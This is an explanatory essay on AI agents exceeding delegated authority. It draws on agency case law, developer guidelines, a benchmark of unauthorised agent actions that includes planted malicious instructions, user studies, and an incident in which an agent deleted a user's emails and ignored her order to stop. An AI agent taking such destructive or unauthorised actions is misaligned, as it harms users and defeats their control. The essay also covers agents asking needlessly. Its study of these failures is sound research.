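Courts dealt with gaps in an agent's authority long before software developers did. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. In 1864 a Liverpool merchant called Livingston wrote to a firm of agents in Mauritius, ordering 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less wouldn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons within that limit, and they shipped it. They thought they could fill the order in parts, but Livingston had meant a single cargo of about 500 tons, so he refused the sugar.

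The House of Lords decided *Ireland v Livingston* in the agents' favour on 30 April 1872, after two lower courts had disagreed about the case. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt restated the principle that an agent does not break the contract by acting on an honest and reasonable interpretation of an instruction. American judges adopted the rule too. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 dispute over a ship's charter, the court said that the agents would not have been liable if the disputed phrase had come from the plaintiff's own letters of instruction.

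*Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a 1921 case from Ceylon, comes closer to the problem of permission than the sugar case, which was about what Livingston had ordered. Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, telegraphed his agent in the East, Gordon Bonas, asking him to get a seller to renew an expired offer. Bonas assumed that he was to accept the offer if the seller renewed it, so he accepted it when the seller did. Weiss had asked only for a renewed offer, but the court held that he was bound because Bonas had fairly and honestly adopted one of two possible readings.

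Weiss had also cabled Bonas to "arrange fibre first", referring to a delayed shipment of bristle fibre. Wartime shipping was scarce, and the only available route cost more. Chief Justice Bertram found that Bonas had promised the seller that Weiss would pay the extra freight, and thought the cable authorised Bonas to make any reasonable arrangement. On that view, an agent told to achieve something may take ordinary steps towards it, even expensive ones, without separate permission for each.

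Under these rulings, the person who could have made an unclear instruction clearer bears the loss it causes. A human assistant who deleted the manager's files would have some defence if "clean up" could reasonably mean "delete" in that office, but the files would still be gone. An AI agent has no money to compensate the manager with, so she may bear the loss however unreasonable its reading was, unless its developer or her employer is liable.

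### When an agent has to ask

The protection has a limit. In the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff observed that an agent can normally act on the instructions it receives. But where an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", he thought the agent might have to check with the principal first, if there was time. The case arose when Indian buyers of a shipment of cloves heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and got an injunction to stop their bank paying under a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller. A second bank had already paid out relying on that promise, and sued. The court ruled against the bank that had made the promise.

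He mentioned modern communications as a reason to expect this. In 1864 a letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks, and the price of sugar could have changed by the time a reply arrived. The office assistant can send a message in a second, but the manager's attention is still scarce, so she may not read it until after the audit.

Goff's test requires an agent's reading to be reasonable as well as honest, so it may not excuse an agent who missed an obvious ambiguity. The test is less helpful for ambiguities that careful people overlook, such as those Ribeiro found in software requirements. It also doesn't cover a clear instruction that omits a limit. "Delete the old versions" has no patent ambiguity, but it leaves out the exception for the draft explaining the third-quarter revenue figure.

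The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, is a better guide to such omissions. An agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct express or imply, and to take steps necessary or incidental to her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what she means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the standard is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would conclude from the context, including the facts the agent knows and its duty of loyalty to her.

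That standard works well for the failed backup. The assistant knows about the failure but the manager doesn't, and a reasonable person who knew that the drive held the only copies would doubt that she had agreed to their destruction. Because the test applies when the assistant decides how to act, the assistant's authority could shrink after she sends the message. If the backup had failed an hour after she sent it, deleting the files would have gone from probably acceptable to very doubtful, even though she had said nothing more.

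The law also limits how far agents may substitute their own judgment for their instructions. In *Philipp*, fraudsters tricked a woman and her husband into moving £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. The Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to question a clear payment instruction that really comes from its customer. Its duty of care applies when the instruction's validity or content is unclear, or when the instruction lets the bank choose how to carry it out.

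The Court based this on the contract between a bank and its customer, so it gives little support for the idea that an office assistant should stay silent about a mistake. Telling the manager about the backup doesn't override her decision. The case does show that a confirmation gives little protection when the person confirming lacks the crucial fact. Mrs Philipp knew how much she was sending and to which account, but not who controlled it.

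### The instructions developers give their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how they want their models to behave, and both address this problem. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. In the reports folder, an agent that read its instructions too literally might rename twenty duplicate files and keep them all, while one that read them too liberally might redesign the finance department's whole filing system.

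Anthropic lists staying within the scope of an assignment among the standards of a good professional. On long tasks, it wants Claude to avoid losing time to waiting, for example by sending a question and carrying on with other work, or by making choices that people can see and reverse. It wants Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. One of the behaviours it considers most important for safety is avoiding high-stakes actions that the people Claude works for have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked".

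The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives similar guidance. It says models should respect both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. In ordinary conversation, that often means making a reasonable attempt and stating the assumption. For highly independent work, the Model Spec also requires that the user, or someone else with the right to decide, understand and confirm a "scope of autonomy", which sets out which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval.

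Anthropic's safety test therefore depends on predicting whether someone would refuse, while OpenAI's scope of autonomy depends on an agreement. Prediction works well for the ledgers, since any manager would forbid destroying them, but badly for drafts the manager has never considered, because she may have no answer to predict. An agreement works better for the drafts if somebody thinks to mention them, but it can't list everything in advance, for the reason Lieber gave in his example of a servant told to buy soup meat.

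Under either approach, an assistant would probably sort the accounts, move the old versions somewhere safe and check before deleting any. The approaches would differ more on a job lasting several days, where OpenAI's calls for a conversation about limits at the start and Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgement along the way.

### How often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within their authority. It opens with a user called Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing important, so a benchmark that scored only harm would count this as a success, even though the agent made decisions when she had asked for suggestions.

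Researchers collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 simulated tasks. Each task has an instruction, a test for completion and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. The agent is able to take these actions but can always finish the task without them. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, making 6,864 runs.

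Zhang and colleagues found that agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs across 168 tasks with ordinary pressures and 118 in which somebody had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The relevant pressures here are the ordinary ones, such as a vague request, an urgent item next to the assigned one, or a proper procedure that takes longer than a shortcut. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was ordinary or malicious, agents acted without authorisation in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions. In the ordinary versions, the rate ranged from 18.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28.7% for GLM 5.3.

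Everyday circumstances led agents to exceed what users had authorised more often than attacks did. Perhaps developers have trained models to distrust planted commands, while an overflowing inbox next to the assigned one looks like more work to do. Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known temptation, and most office tasks don't contain one, so they go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them.

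The count also misses any action not listed for its task. Even listed actions can be hard to judge. In one run, a user asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, while the model used to judge the runs classified it as harmless context. Their verdicts matched on 97 of 100 runs, so such disagreements don't much affect the total. But they suggest that the boundary between following an instruction and exceeding it is vague.

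An agent that oversteps on a task once seems likely to do so again on the same task. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 720 combinations of an agent and a task three times, including both benign and malicious tasks. At least one run overstepped in 24.3% of the combinations. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. Running a job again is therefore a poor way to check whether an agent will respect its limits.

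More reasoning had no consistent effect on overstepping. Across all tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort than at low effort (13.9% versus 17.0%), but Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6% versus 16.2%). An agent can use the extra effort to work out how to do something without considering whether it should.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. These figures again include the malicious tasks, and they don't prove that asking caused the difference, because agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed, which made questions about permission as useful as they could be. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked only after the first unauthorised action.

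### An instruction that disappeared

Emily's case resembles a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to delete. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages and didn't stop when she told it to (Yan 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, citing *Fast Company*).

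Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. By her account, her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation to fit the model's memory limit, and the compression dropped her instruction to wait. She had to run to the computer to stop the deletions.

Yue had stated the limit explicitly, so the agent's instructions had no gap at first. The gap appeared during the work, leaving the agent with a goal, a full inbox and the technical ability to delete. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes tasks with this kind of pressure, in which a large but ordinary collection of material pushes an early limit out of view.

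A person might also forget an instruction, but would probably find it odd to delete hundreds of somebody else's emails without having discussed it. General values could likewise have stopped the agent after it lost the instruction. A technical limit would have been more dependable, since an agent without access to the delete function can't delete anything, however much of the conversation it loses. The manager could do the same by giving the assistant a login that can move files but not delete them, though such limits also block deletions she wants.

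### Whether people refuse when asked

Permission rules might be both firm and flexible if people write their own. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

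One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged for review. A third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table gives averages per person.

| Who decided when to ask | Requests for approval | Unrequested actions stopped, out of 7 | Total time, in seconds |
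|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since the assistant always asked | 18.0 | 4.2 | 142 |
| A model | 10.0 | 3.8 | 120 |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 2.8 | 129 |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and later approved 133 of the 199 requests that concerned unrequested actions. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked no necessary action, only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that, though, and "ask" is a sensible choice before seeing the cases.

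Approving an unrequested action may not be a mistake. If the manager says yes to deleting a timesheet, the assistant has her permission, even if her original message didn't cover it. Yan counts "overreach" by comparing actions with the assigned tasks, so the count may include extras that people liked. In the third group, all 31 people who were asked to let the assistant call the airport and confirm a flight agreed.

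Other approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day began, when they described how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the third group, 56 requests for approval concerned unrequested actions that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or clicked through without much thought. Either way, their answers depended on when and how they were asked, as the research on constructed preferences would predict.

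The participants had nothing at stake, because the emails and money weren't real. Yan also added people to the third group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The comparison of approval rates is weaker than the comparison of outcomes, because people in the third group saw requests only for categories they had marked "ask". Still, in all three groups, more than a third of the people who were asked whether to permanently delete the timesheet said yes. Real users are evidently less vigilant than the simulated user in Zhang and colleagues' tests, who refused every forbidden action.

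### Complaints about both errors

An agent can also fail by asking for permission it already has. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of failure in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model extracted 6,623 passages describing a failure and sorted them into 23 categories. In 498 passages the agent widened the scope of its task, and in 276 it took a consequential step without checking. In only 81 did it ask when it should have proceeded.

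The posts contain nearly ten times as many passages about agents overstepping as about agents asking needlessly, but this doesn't tell us how often either happens. One post can contain several passages, and we don't know how many tasks the writers delegated without incident. People are also more likely to write about a deleted database than an unnecessary question, because it makes a better story. Some oversteps never reach Reddit because the user didn't notice them. The model also missed about a third of the failures that human reviewers identified in a check of 95 posts.

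Mittal and colleagues don't treat the Reddit counts as rates, and their survey of 73 experienced users of AI agents supports this choice. The share of users who had personally encountered a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (the rank correlation was 0.03).

The survey is more useful for comparing how much the errors matter to people. People rated needless questions 1.93 on a five-point scale of seriousness, significantly lower than the other failures. Acting without checking was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and most participants worked in software or research. They also rated failures they had experienced as less serious than those they had only imagined, so some of the fear of agents overstepping may come from unfamiliarity.

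### Choosing between overstepping and deferring

The survey supports leaning towards deference when authority is unclear. The manager notices a needless question at once and can tell the assistant to stop asking, but she may not discover an unauthorised deletion until an auditor requests the file. If the assistant never learns that she would have objected, it may do the same thing next quarter.

Yan's results suggest that an agent shouldn't lean too far toward asking. People who were asked to approve every action handled 18 requests and stopped an average of 4.2 of the seven unrequested actions, but they also blocked about 6% of the necessary ones. A model that chose when to ask flagged all seven unrequested actions and only three necessary ones. With its help, people stopped nearly as many unrequested actions with eight fewer requests. The study covered a single scripted day, and other errands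 might be harder to sort. Still, it is evidence that an assistant can skip many permission requests without much loss of protection.

The assistant can often avoid both errors by choosing a smaller step that it clearly has authority to take. Moving old versions into an archive subfolder achieves what the manager wants for the auditors and lets her decide whether to destroy them. But it does not free up disk space, which she may also have wanted. A smaller step also doesn't help if it is still outside the assistant's role. For example, moving files out of a colleague's folder is reversible, but the colleague may be looking for them that afternoon.

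Deferring can itself be a failure. If the assistant is responsible for the drive and finds that last night's backup failed, it should run the backup again. Hardly any manager would object, and waiting until morning for approval would leave the only copies at risk for another night. Bertram's view that an agent may make any reasonable arrangement fits this case well. It fits much less well if rerunning the backup would mean paying an outside contractor, since the manager might reasonably want to be consulted first.

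When a question is worth asking, the assistant should ask directly for permission. "Do you still need the old versions?" is a question about her wishes, and she might answer "no" meaning only that she won't be opening them. The assistant could instead ask, "May I permanently delete these 40 files tonight? Last night's backup failed, so these are the only copies." This requests authority and tells her the relevant fact, which Mrs Philipp's bank could not have done for Mrs Philipp. It also makes her less likely to approve the deletion by mistake if she answers in a hurry, though Yan's participants approved many actions that the assistant had described to them plainly.

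The assistant should apply her answer only to what it asked about. One of the ordinary pressures in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is an old instruction that still seems to apply after circumstances have changed. If she approves the deletion of 40 files before this audit, the assistant shouldn't treat that as permission to delete whatever looks superseded before the next audit. To limit repeated questions, Yan suggests that after several similar approvals, the system could propose a narrow standing rule for the user to confirm. The manager's rule might allow the assistant to delete duplicates of final accounts once a backup has succeeded, and require it to ask about everything else.
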